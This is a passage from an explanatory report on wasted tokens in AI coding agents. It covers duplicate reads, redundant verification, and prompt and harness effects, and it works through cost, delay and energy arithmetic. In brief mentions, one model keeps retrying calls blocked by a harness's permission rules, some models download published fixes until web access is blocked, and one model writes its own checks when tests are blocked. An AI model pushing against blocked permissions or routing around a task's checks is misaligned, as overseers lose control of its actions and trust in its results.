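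Six models declined 63.4% of unanswerable questions when their instructions included examples of appropriate refusals, up from 50.2% without them. The examples lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points and reduced the cost per correct response by a fifth. A company's savings would depend on the share of its users' questions that are unanswerable. That share is unlikely to be half, and Xie and colleagues drew their questions from existing test sets instead of real search logs.

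### Repeated file actions in coding agents

Coding agents need tools for almost everything they do, so removing the tools reveals little, and researchers look for repeated actions instead. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compares eight models on 500 software repair tasks, running each task four times. On the 230 tasks that every model solved, the more expensive models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, viewed and edited files more often than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. About half of the more expensive models' file actions repeated an action on the same file.

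A similar pattern appeared within single tasks. The researchers ranked each model's four runs at a task by cost. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and repeated views and edits were much more frequent in the expensive runs. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off.

Repeated actions on a file can serve different purposes. An agent may read the top of a long file and later the bottom, or reread the file after an edit to check the change. Two edits to one file may repair two different functions. The count includes all of these along with the pointless second reading in the date repair, so it doesn't establish how much of the repetition was waste or whether the agent could have stopped earlier.

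The direction of causation is also unclear. Suppose the agent repairs the date function on its first attempt in one run, for $1. In another run, its first edit fails the test, so it rereads the file, edits it again and passes, for $2. The second run costs more and repeats more actions, and both runs succeed, so accuracy is the same at both costs. Yet the second run would have failed without the repeated actions. Comparing runs of the same task controls for the task's difficulty, but not for how well each run started.

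The researchers describe the repetition only as potentially redundant and note that it doesn't dominate every expensive run. Waste is more likely here because the harness kept the full history in context, so the agents never had to fetch a file again to replace a lost copy. Only a removal test could show how much of the repetition was waste.

Token use on the 100 tasks that no model solved is a stronger sign of waste. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on these than on the tasks every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. An agent can't always tell in advance that it will fail, but the gap between models suggests that some are much slower to give up.

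### Overlapping tool results

Comparing the text that tools return avoids some of this ambiguity, since views of different parts of a file will share little text. *TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna on software repair tasks and found that 41.75% of tool results overlapped with at least one other result in the same run.

A single shared line is enough to count as overlap, and program files share many lines, such as common imports, so this figure doesn't imply a large saving. For each pair of results, Xiao and colleagues divided the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across the two. The median was 5.9% and the mean 18.1%, so a few pairs were near copies and most had little in common.

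In one example, an agent edits a file and displays its changes. Two steps later, it uses a single command to run the project's tests and display the changes again, although it has edited nothing in between. Only the repeated lines are waste, because the tests returned a new error that would have been lost if the whole call had been deleted.

When Xiao and colleagues removed overlapping lines and changed nothing else, input tokens fell by only 1.56%. That figure is a better starting point for an estimate than 41.75%, although it probably understates how much could be saved. Their method compares each new result with only the most recent ones, and overlapping results were typically four steps apart.

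The complete method saved much more. It also converts older results into compact images, which take fewer tokens, and clears earlier results once the agent edits the code. On 400 tasks, it cut input tokens by 33% and cost by 21%, with no measurable change in success. Most of that saving came from text that the harness kept resending after the agent had fetched it for good reason, and the original calls may all have been necessary.

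Xiao and colleagues also tested the agent after telling it where the faulty code was. It solved 78 of 100 tasks, compared with 77 when it had to find the location itself, and used 30% fewer input tokens. But the search for the code, like the drawer searches in the household simulation, is unnecessary only in hindsight.

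## Telling trained habits from the effects of prompts and harnesses

Xiao and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling their agent where the faulty code was, so the prompt change explains the fall in input tokens. Investigators can trace waste to its source the same way, by changing one part of the system at a time.

Suppose the agent in the date repair often runs its test a second time on unchanged code. An investigator first repeats the task with nothing changed to learn how often the second test occurs. They then change the prompt's wording, the harness and the model one at a time, restoring each before changing the next and keeping the task and reasoning effort the same.

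| Change | If the second test disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording probably triggered it | The wording is probably not the cause |
| Harness | The harness caused it, or the model learned it for that harness | The model or the task is a more likely source |
| Model | Something about the first model, possibly its training, produced it | Both models learned it, or the task invites it |

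A behavior that persists across several prompts and harnesses is the best candidate for a trained habit. Changing the model is less informative than it seems, because models differ in size and design as well as training, and separately trained models can learn the same habit.

A more direct test compares versions of one model that differ only in their training. *Harness-S* (2026) compares a base model, a version trained with GRPO and a version trained with the paper's own method, all in the same harness. On tasks in simulated apps, the third version repeated code execution less often than the GRPO version, but more often read data back after writing it. When something blocked the tests in programming tasks, the third version switched to writing its own checks in 48.5% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the GRPO version. Training therefore caused these differences. The developer of a commercial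 model can run this test, but customers usually can't because they have only the finished version. The developer can also search the training records, as OpenAI did for the goblin habit.

### Repeating runs with nothing changed

Identical runs of an agent can differ a great deal, so every comparison needs reruns as a control. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models through three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 hard software repairs, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Someone who ran each harness only once could easily have mistaken chance differences for effects of the harness.

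In Smékal's experiments, the costs of identical runs also varied, typically differing from their average by a factor of about 1.34. With that much variation, five runs of a task under each of two conditions can't reliably distinguish a cost difference of less than about 44% from chance. With twenty runs under each condition, that threshold falls to about 20%.

Reasoning effort also has to stay fixed, because it changes the effect of the prompt. When Smékal removed the concrete examples of correct behavior from a task description, Kimi K3 took 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% more at maximum effort.

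### What the prompt causes

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) varied the prompt and the harness across 4,644 runs. Their employer, PointFive, sells software for controlling cloud and AI costs, including a product for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding waste. But they fixed their hypotheses, measures and thresholds before seeing any results, which left them less room to choose favorable ones.

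The main experiments used six large open models and 24 small programming tasks, such as correcting a function that returned the amount of a discount instead of the discounted price. A plain prompt gave the goal, scope, success criteria and test command, and told the agent to stop when the tests passed. Other versions added an instruction to the same text.

| Added instruction | Reasoning compared with the plain prompt | Content of the reasoning |
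|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4–7.4 times | About three more approaches that the model worked out and discarded |
| Think very deeply and verify every step | 1.6–2.2 times | More text, but no more hypotheses or checks |
| Be absolutely certain of the result | 1.3–1.9 times | Repeated checks of facts already settled |
| The same requirements, restated | About the same | |
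| Work efficiently and stop when the criteria pass | 0.5–1.2 times | No loss of diagnosis or final testing |

Restating the requirements made the prompt longer without adding reasoning, so the content of the other instructions must have caused the increases in reasoning. Asking for several approaches did not raise the success rate. Agents solved 95.2% of tasks with the request and 96.5% without it. But the tasks were too easy to reveal a small benefit, and almost none depended on a choice between designs, where comparing approaches is most likely to help.

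A model that writes out three alternatives because the user asked for several is following instructions, and deleting the request removes the extra output. But the size of the reaction varies by model. The same sentence multiplied reasoning by 2.4 for Nvidia's Nemotron and by 7.4 for Kimi K2.6. In Claude Code, the demand for certainty roughly quadrupled Claude Sonnet 5's output, a larger effect than it had on any of the open models. Training may well have made some models more prone to overreact, in which case both the prompt and the training contribute to the waste.

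Ratios can exaggerate such differences. Kimi K3 used 16.6 times as much reasoning when asked for several approaches, but its baseline median was only 55 tokens. It wasted a median of 625 tokens under that instruction, compared with 1,606 for the previous generation of Kimi models.

An investigator should also reword the prompt more than once. Weinberger and Hozez tested four paraphrases of a prompt asking for several approaches on three models. All four increased reasoning, by factors ranging from 3.0 for the concise version to 6.7 for the verbose one. If the original request caused the waste, a paraphrase would leave most of that waste in place, and the investigator might wrongly rule out the prompt.

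The instruction to work efficiently hurt performance on one task, which had an ambiguous description. Agents given this instruction failed hidden tests in three of five runs because they stopped before reading the file that contained the actual requirements. Agents given the plain prompt passed in all five runs.

### Redundant verification and half the cost

Weinberger and Hozez also had a language model annotate 2,801 runs with readable reasoning. The model was not given the prompt the agent had received. Among other things, it counted redundant verification, meaning checks that re-established a settled fact without new evidence. The last column below is the number of runs multiplied by their mean cost.

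| Redundant verification | Runs | Median cost | Mean cost | Median tool calls | Share of total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 21% |
| Level 1 | 835 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 8 | 20% |
| Level 2 | 168 | 2.36 | 4.34 | 9 | 10% |
| Level 3 or more | 213 | 18.25 | 17.74 | 15 | 50% |

The 213 runs with the most redundant verification, 7.6% of the total, accounted for about half the cost. Their median cost was about 18 times that of the clean runs, and they were no more successful.

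Removing redundant checks might not halve the bill. These runs made only 2.5 times as many tool calls as the clean ones, so each call must also have cost more. The harness is a likely cause. Claude Code sends far more text on every turn than PI.DEV, the other harness in the main experiments, and about half of its tool calls run tests, compared with 22% under PI.DEV. If the heavily redundant runs came mostly from Claude Code, the harness would have increased both the amount of checking and the cost of each turn. Weinberger and Hozez don't report how these runs divide between harnesses.

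The effect was much smaller in the controlled comparisons, where the demand for certainty typically added one redundant check and 1.75 tool calls after the tests had passed. In a separate count using fixed rules, the agent reran a passing test without an edit in between in only about 6% of all runs. The share of cost also comes from a benchmark partly designed to induce waste, so there is no reason to expect such runs to make up half of an ordinary bill.

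### What the harness causes

On the same tasks, with the same models and prompts, Claude Code cost 5–30 times as much per successful task as PI.DEV, at similar success rates. Weinberger and Hozez attribute the gap to Claude Code's fixed instructions and tool descriptions, which came to 16,000–20,000 tokens (12–15 times as many as PI.DEV's), and to its longer runs, which took 2–7 times as many turns.

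Liu and Han found much smaller differences on real software repairs. The most expensive of their three harnesses cost 8% more per run than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Task size probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, since a large fixed prompt makes up most of the cost of a tiny repair but a smaller share of a long run, where the history keeps growing. A small fixed prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the least fixed text but used the most tokens of the three harnesses, and it needed 141 steps where Claude Code needed 104.

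Some waste clearly depends on the harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) counted turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command. With both models they tested, the OpenCode harness averaged about two such turns per task, while the Goose harness averaged 0.2–0.3. These turns can contain useful reasoning, but a roughly tenfold gap with both models suggests that the harness causes the difference.

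The main result, a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, is less reliable. Goose's reported total for one model averages about 750 tokens per turn. That is too low for a harness that resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history each turn, so the total probably omits most of the input.

A pattern can also depend on the combination of model and harness. In Weinberger and Hozez's most extreme cases, GLM kept making calls that Claude Code's permission rules blocked, with up to 79 failed calls in a run. These loops occurred with several different prompts, so the prompt's wording was not the cause. Weinberger and Hozez attribute the loops to the harness, but they describe them only for that model, so GLM's reaction to refusals may be part of the cause.

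### The same effort control in two harnesses

How much a remedy saves can also depend on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez used the same software to adjust Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning effort on the same five tasks in two harnesses. The adjustment cut costs by about 19% under Claude Code and about 75% under DeepSeek Harness, where the average run fell from 27.5 cents to 7.0 cents. Every run under DeepSeek Harness succeeded, with and without the adjustment.

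The savings were larger under DeepSeek Harness because its configuration turned on heavy reasoning for every request by default. Most of the excess came from this setting, but someone who saw only that result might have concluded that Sonnet 5 had a strong habit of overthinking. The tasks were easy and mostly designed to provoke waste, so neither percentage is a forecast of savings on ordinary work.

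Models can solve fewer hard tasks at lower effort. Weinberger and Hozez gave two models 25 difficult software repairs in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 17 at low effort and 16 at the highest setting, while the cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $3.62. Claude Sonnet 5, however, solved 12 at low effort and 19 at high effort, so much of its added reasoning was probably useful. The sample is small, and several of the differences disappeared in repeat runs.

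### Kimi K3 in five harnesses

Zeng and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and open-ended tasks from MCP-Atlas, changing only the harness. They ran it at the same reasoning effort in OpenCode, OpenClaw, OpenHands, Hermes and Moonshot's own Kimi Code CLI. The model wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another, so a count of reasoning tokens from a single harness is a poor measure of how much the model tends to overthink.

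They then inspected the harnesses' code to find out why particular patterns occurred. The retries caused by the wrong Python environment appeared in OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout value that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. Both problems are harness faults, so retraining Kimi K3 to retry less would have left their causes in place and might have made the model worse at recovering from errors it could fix.

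Simple properties of a harness didn't predict waste. OpenClaw offered many more tools than the other harnesses but produced only a moderate share of waste. An investigator therefore needs to read both the trajectories and the code to find the cause.

Kimi K3's tendency to recall a project's original fix and then abandon it is the main candidate for a trained habit. It persisted in every harness. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw it on MCP-Atlas, but this is little evidence either way, because those tasks have no original fix to recall.

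The software repairs come from public projects, so Kimi K3's training text may include some of the fixes. The model might recall them simply because they are relevant, without having been rewarded for it. Or reinforcement learning on similar repairs might have rewarded recall whenever the remembered fix was right, and the habit might have persisted in cases where the model remembers the fix poorly. Recalling a likely fix and checking it might also be a sensible strategy that sometimes fails, which would make it a detour.

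Other models also look for the original fix when they can. In Liu and Han's early runs, before they blocked web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Deciding between the explanations for Kimi K3 would require comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, in the same harness and on the same repairs.

### When habits and harnesses mix

A behavior that disappears in a new harness may still come from training. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness had success rates as much as 29 points lower in another, while base models without that training varied far less. A model could learn a wasteful routine in the same way and show it only where the tools and prompts resemble those in training.

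A routine that begins as an effect of the harness can also become a trained habit. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models trained in harnesses with a fixed routine, such as planning before solving or drafting before verifying. After training, the models followed a similar routine without the harness and performed as well or better. On a legal benchmark, putting the harness back interfered with the reasoning the model had learned. A company that keeps the old harness may therefore pay for both the harness's routine and the model's own.

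To detect such combinations, researchers can run every model in every harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate how far each pairing departs from what its parts would predict:

departure = result for the pairing − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

They apply this to how often runs finish properly, and find that the departures for some pairings change direction between benchmarks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) uses the same kind of design to divide up the variation in scores on 107 medical tasks, with five models, five harnesses and three runs of each combination. About a quarter of the variation comes from the harness, including how well it suits particular models.

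That quarter describes task scores, not waste. Applying the method to waste would still not yield the share due to training, as these invented counts of needless tests per run illustrate:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 and harness A each average 3 tests, and the overall average is 2, so the predicted number for the pair is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. The actual number is 5, which is 1 more than predicted. The method assigns a third of the variation each to the model, the harness and their pairing. Yet the four extra tests occur only when model 1 runs in harness A, so replacing either one would remove all of them.

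The method also leaves out the one needless test that occurs in every combination, because it doesn't vary. These tests make up half of the eight in the table. They might come from a habit that both models learned, as we would expect if outcome-only reward produces such habits widely.

### How much waste comes from training

No study here shows what percentage of waste comes from training. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 18% of output is waste from all causes combined. Weinberger and Hozez varied prompts, effort and harnesses, but they didn't compare versions of a model from different stages of training. *Harness-S* does compare such versions, but it measures how often particular behaviors occur, not how much waste they cause.

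The waste that remains after changing the prompt and the harness isn't a safe substitute for that percentage. It can be too high, because the task itself may cause some of the remaining behavior, or too low, because a new harness may suppress a habit that the model learned in the old one. An estimator can report how much each change saved and which behaviors persisted, but should record the cause of the remaining waste as unknown unless someone has compared versions of the model.

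## Turning waste into money, delay and load

Estimating the cost of a wasteful behavior doesn't require knowing whether training, the prompt or the harness caused it. The cost depends on how much text the behavior adds, how often the model later reads that text, and how many extra turns the behavior takes.

### The cost of a run

Weinberger and Hozez calculate the cost of a run by adding up its turns:

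cost of a run = sum over all turns of (tokens in each billed category × price of that category) + tool fees.

A hypothetical run of 40 turns starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. On each turn the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 3,500, so the context grows by 4,000. The harness caches all of it. At illustrative prices, a million tokens cost $3.75 to write to the cache, $0.30 to read from it and $15 to generate as output.

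| Category | Tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache write | 176,000 | $0.66 | 32% |
| Cache read | 3,744,000 | $1.12 | 54% |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.30 | 14% |
| Total | 3,940,000 | $2.08 | |

Cache reads are the largest cost, although each cached token read costs a fiftieth as much as an output token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that cache reads were also the largest cost in every phase of software repairs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, from setup to final checks. In one trajectory traced turn by turn, the cost of cache reads rose slowly and steadily. Sudden jumps in cost came from turns that added new text, for example by opening a file or running tests.

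Tools that run on the user's own machine have no fees, but their results still enter the context. Weinberger and Hozez estimate that these results account for 4–12% of the cost of a run.

### A duplicate file read

Suppose the agent rereads a file about a quarter of the way through this run, when the context has reached 60,000 tokens and 30 turns remain. The request takes 100 output tokens, and the second copy of the file adds 4,000 tokens to the context. The exchange also adds one turn, on which the model reads the entire context again. The last column uses Claude Sonnet 5's uncached input price of $3 per million tokens, as given in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026).

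| Part of the cost | Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the second copy | 4,000 | 1.50¢ | 1.20¢ |
| Reading it again on 30 turns | 120,000 | 3.60¢ | 36.00¢ |
| One extra pass over the context | 60,000 | 1.80¢ | 18.00¢ |
| Writing the request | 100 | 0.15¢ | 0.15¢ |
| Total | 184,100 | 7.05¢ | 55.35¢ |

The duplicate costs about 7 cents, or about $70,000 over a million runs if it happens once in each. Rereading the copy accounts for half of the cost, and the extra pass accounts for another quarter. The request accounts for 2%, but it is the only part included in a count of wasted output tokens.

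Without caching, the same mistake costs nearly eight times as much, or about $550,000 over a million runs. Caching can also fail partway through a run if a tool takes so long that the provider discards the stored text. The harness then has to store all 60,000 tokens again, which costs 22.5 cents instead of 1.8. This adds about as much to the bill as three duplicate reads.

In this run, a duplicate costs the same whether it comes early or late. The model rereads an early copy more often, but a late one requires an extra pass over a longer context. With five turns left, rereading the copy costs only 0.6 cents, but the context has grown to 160,000 tokens, so the extra pass costs 4.8 cents and the total is again 7.05 cents. The two effects cancel because the copy is exactly as long as the text that an average turn adds. A longer file costs more if the agent duplicates it early, while a repeated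 command with a short result costs more late in the run.

Current prices change the proportions. At the late-2026 rates for Claude Fable 5.2, the duplicate would cost 8 cents, and half of that would be for storing the copy, because Anthropic now charges 50 times as much for a cache write as for a cache read. Comparing models by headline price alone can also mislead buyers. Pike notes that Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens for its coding model, Composer, and 40% of that for cached text, compared with 10% for Claude. Composer's input price is a sixth of Sonnet 5's, but its price for rereading cached text is two thirds of Sonnet 5's.

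### Including failed runs

The cost per successful task includes failed runs, which the customer also pays for. If 80% of the runs in the example succeed, each success costs $2.60. A duplicate read that adds 7.05 cents to every run then adds 8.8 cents per success, or 17.6 cents if only 40% of runs succeed.

This measure counts only the tokens a failed run used. That's reasonable if the company can recognize a failure and rerun the agent. But often a person has to find and repair the damage, and the estimate should then include that expense. If each failure takes $20 of someone's time, a change that saves 7 cents a run but lowers the success rate by one percentage point loses money, because the added failures cost an average of 20 cents a run. The break-even point is a drop of about a third of a percentage point, which a small test would be unlikely to detect.

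A wasteful agent can also add costs elsewhere. Pike describes a startup whose coding agents were costing $10,000 a week. Agents in Cursor's cloud service submitted intermediate work about ten times as often as sessions guided by a person. Each submission set off automated tests and further checks by language models, none of which would appear in the trajectory of the agent that caused them. The agents also ran tests in a mode that printed every detail, when they only needed to read that the tests had passed. Pike reports cutting the spending sharply within days while keeping most of the pace of work, but gives no figure for the reduction.

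### Delay

A model writes its output one token at a time, so unneeded text takes time in proportion to its length:

delay = extra output tokens ÷ writing speed + starting time of each extra turn + waiting time for tools.

At 80 tokens a second, 1,000 unneeded reasoning tokens take 12.5 seconds. The table compares them with two other kinds of waste at the same point in the hypothetical run. It leaves out the time extra turns take to start, which varies between providers, and the brief time it takes to open a file. The last column values a waiting person's time at $60 an hour.

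| Waste | Token cost | Delay | Cost of a person waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | 2.8¢ | 12.5 seconds | 21¢ |
| Duplicate file read | 7.1¢ | 1.3 seconds | 2¢ |
| Repeating a two-minute test | 2.1¢ | 2 minutes | $2.01 |

The cost of the reasoning includes rereading it on the remaining turns. That cost falls to 1.5 cents if the provider drops old reasoning from the context.

The item that uses the fewest tokens is by far the most expensive if someone is waiting for the result. If the agent works overnight, the delay may cost nothing, and the duplicate read is the better target. An estimator should therefore record delay separately and convert it into money only for runs that keep someone waiting.

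In Weinberger and Hozez's measurements, the runs with the most redundant verification cost about 18 times as much as clean runs but took only three times as long. This ratio may overstate the extra cost for a company with good caching, because their cost chart leaves out the caching discount. Asking the agent to be absolutely certain typically added about four seconds, and in the most extreme loop the agent reran a test suite six times after it had passed. Tests finish quickly on their small programming tasks, but in a large project with a twenty-minute suite, the same loop would add two hours.

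The estimate that 18% of output is waste converts more directly into time than into money. If the model writes at a constant speed, that waste takes up 18% of its writing time. Its share of the whole run will be smaller, because tools also take time.

### Load and energy

Hardware can't serve other users during the time it spends generating unneeded tokens. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described Google as "supply constrained", meaning customers wanted more computing capacity than it could provide. When capacity is that scarce, one customer's unneeded tokens can delay or displace another customer's work.

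According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index for running models also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A processor's raw speed is therefore a poor guide to how much agent work a data center can handle, or how much of its capacity a wasteful behavior uses.

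Energy has to be calculated from the server's power draw and output rate, because an agent's requests vary too much in size for a per-request average to be useful. One request might be a short question and another might contain 180,000 tokens of context. If a server draws 10 kilowatts and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all users, each token takes 2 joules. At that rate, 1,000 unneeded reasoning tokens take about 0.56 watt-hours, or 556 kilowatt-hours over a million runs. An operator can replace these invented figures with measurements, and should add the energy used to cool the data center.

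At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $56, while the tokens cost $15,000 at the illustrative output price. Even if energy use were ten times as high, electricity would be less than 4% of the price. Token prices mostly reflect other things, so the percentage saved on the bill is not a measure of the percentage of energy saved. The mismatch is worse for input tokens, because reading from the cache avoids most of the original computation and each type of input token needs its own measurement.

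### Why 18% of output is not 18% of the bill

Output is only part of the bill, but cutting it can also reduce the other parts. In the 40-turn run, 18% of the output is 3,600 tokens, which cost 5.4 cents at the output price, or 2.6% of the bill. If the model takes the same number of turns but writes less in each, it also has less to store and reread, and the saving rises to 8.7 cents, or 4.2%.

The saving is much larger if the waste consists of whole turns. Removing seven of the forty turns cuts output by 17.5% and also removes those turns' tool results and seven passes over the context. The run then costs $1.59 instead of $2.08. This 24% saving exceeds the share of output removed because the model has less context to process in every remaining turn. The same amount of wasted output can therefore account for 3% to 24% of the bill, depending on whether the agent would have needed fewer turns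 without it.

An estimator should first separate wasted text within useful turns from whole turns that the agent could have skipped. Much of the 18% comes from detours, which often take whole turns but are hard to avoid, so the upper end of the range is a poor forecast.

### From a sample to a year's bill

To scale up, the estimator multiplies the number of runs by the share of runs with the behavior, the cost per occurrence and the fraction that a fix would remove. All of these except the number of runs are uncertain. For a million runs a year, an estimate for the duplicate read might look like this:

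| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a duplicate read | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Cost per occurrence | 4¢ | 7¢ | 8¢ |
| Fraction that a fix removes | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Yearly saving | $1,000 | $5,250 | $16,000 |

The low and high totals are unlikely, because every factor would have to be at its extreme. Even the high total is well below the $70,000 that results from assuming a duplicate in every run and a perfect fix. The share of runs with a duplicate is the most valuable factor to measure next, because it varies fourfold and the others vary only twofold.

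The cost per occurrence should be a mean, because a few very expensive runs can make up much of the total and a median would not reflect them. The sample also has to cover the full range of the company's work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive software task used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest, and some runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30.

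People can't easily choose a representative sample by judging which tasks look hard. Human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to token use (rank correlation 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), and 6.7% of tasks rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

Agents don't predict their own costs reliably either. When the researchers asked eight models to inspect a task and predict their own token use, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all the models tended to guess too low. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task and were moderately accurate, so they might give early warning of an expensive run. Past bills are a better basis for a yearly estimate.

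### Token volumes and what companies spend

Companies publish total token volumes more readily than the breakdown needed to find waste. In the third quarter of 2025, Google reported that customers using its models directly through its APIs used 7 billion tokens a minute. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the figure at about 22 billion in July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had reached nearly 32 billion by October. That is about four and a half times the volume a year earlier, or nearly 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

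The 18% can't be applied to Pichai's whole total, because it covers only output and his total doesn't separate output from input. Doing so would suggest that Google's customers waste 250 trillion tokens a month. If output were 2.7% of the tokens, as in Smékal's coding runs, the wasted output would be under 7 trillion. Google's customers also do many things besides running agents, so neither number is a usable estimate of waste. A credible total for a provider would need the provider's own records, divided by billing category and type of work, with a sample of trajectories from each checked for waste.

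Pichai says that nearly 500 cloud customers each used more than a trillion tokens in a year. SemiAnalysis, an analysis firm, says Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February 2026.

Ramp, which manages company spending and can see what its customers pay, reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the top 1% of firms spent $7,205 per employee on AI in August 2026, down 9.7% from July. Ramp warns that this group is small and its figures volatile, and that many engineers take time off in August. SemiAnalysis puts yearly spending per employee at almost $90,000 for a firm at the 99th percentile and about $7,300 for one at the 90th. A 5% saving would therefore be worth about $4,500 per employee per year to the first firm and $365 to the second, so the same fix can be worth making at one company and not at another.

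Spending on AI grew very fast before it slowed. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending to more value for customers. The AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. That total includes computing for research and training as well as for serving customers' requests.

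### Who pays for the waste

Under per-token prices, the customer pays for every unneeded token, including those in runs that fail. The provider earns revenue from these tokens, so it has a short-term incentive to keep them. Competition gives it a reason to remove them. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month when a new model appears. A provider whose models need twice as many tokens per task may lose those customers, but only if they compare the cost of completed tasks, because per-token prices don't show the difference.

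Waste can look like an improvement when it lowers the average price per token. The 40-turn run averages 53 cents per million tokens. The duplicate read adds 184,100 tokens at an average of 38 cents per million, because most of them are cheap cache reads, so the total bill rises while the average price falls. The same effect appears across the market. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that longer agent runs are helping to pull average prices down because so much of their input is cached.

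Companies that resell access to models operate between the model providers and the customers. Cursor charges a markup on what it pays Anthropic and OpenAI for its cloud agents, so each wasted token brings it a little more revenue. It therefore has a weaker incentive to cut waste than its customers do, though it can also lose them to a rival.

With a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra computing until the user reaches a limit. The user loses time and reaches the limit sooner. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* argues that subscriptions work for chat because a typical user's consumption is bounded and predictable, and that this assumption doesn't hold for agents. Providers can respond by making the agent more efficient, but they can also lower the limits or charge for use beyond them. Pike's startup first noticed its problem from a stream of emails about such charges.

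A company that charges for results, such as each support request its agent resolves, pays for all the waste itself, so it has the strongest reason to remove it. Few companies can price this way safely. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Jiaxin Pei, who worked on *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, sees unpredictable token costs as the main obstacle, because sellers learn what a task cost only after the agent has finished it.

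Google also pays for the tokens in its search engine's AI-written answers, rather than charging users for them. Pichai says that in the second quarter of 2026, the cost of responses in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, fell to its lowest level since launch. He credits improved engineering and hardware, which doesn't tell us whether the model wrote less unneeded text. The drop does show that a company works on the cost when it pays for the tokens itself.

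A company that runs an open model on its own servers pays for the machines whether or not they are busy. If they are idle half the time, cutting waste saves little beyond some electricity. If they are full, the same cut shortens the queue or postpones the purchase of another server. A company can only switch off whole servers, so removing a tenth of the work lets a company with ten full servers switch one off, but a company with one server has to keep it running. A commercial provider's per-token prices would misstate the savings in both cases.

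The people who could change an agent's behavior often don't see what it costs. Pike points out that staff at AI developers are shielded from token prices, and cites an OpenAI post that put the cost of an agent's failed attempt at "near zero". A customer would be billed for that attempt. Some companies have even treated heavy use as a sign of success. Pike mentions that StrongDM recommended spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day. Employees who are expected to use more tokens have little reason to report waste, such as an agent reading every file twice.

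### Falling prices and rising use

A habit that is expensive today may not stay expensive. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the duplicate read over a million runs would drop from $70,000 to about $5,400 in a year, so a fix would have to pay for itself sooner. If prices fell steadily and the system did a million runs every year, removing the habit now would save about $25,000 in the first year and only about $2,000 in all later years combined.

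Few companies will see their costs fall that fast. The estimate tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so a company gets the full benefit only if it switches to a cheaper model whenever one becomes good enough. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold on another. A company that always buys the most capable model gains much less. Pike lists Claude Fable at $10 per million input tokens in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $8. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models had been rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

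The price businesses pay per token has fallen at a rate between these extremes. Phillips reports that Ramp's index of prices paid to OpenAI and Anthropic was 48% lower in October 2026 than at its peak in late February. At that pace, prices would fall a little under threefold in a year. The decline reflects switches to cheaper models and more caching as well as price cuts. Phillips puts the peak at $1.22 per million tokens, while Ramp puts it at $1.15 in March, so the index is better evidence of the direction than of the exact amount.

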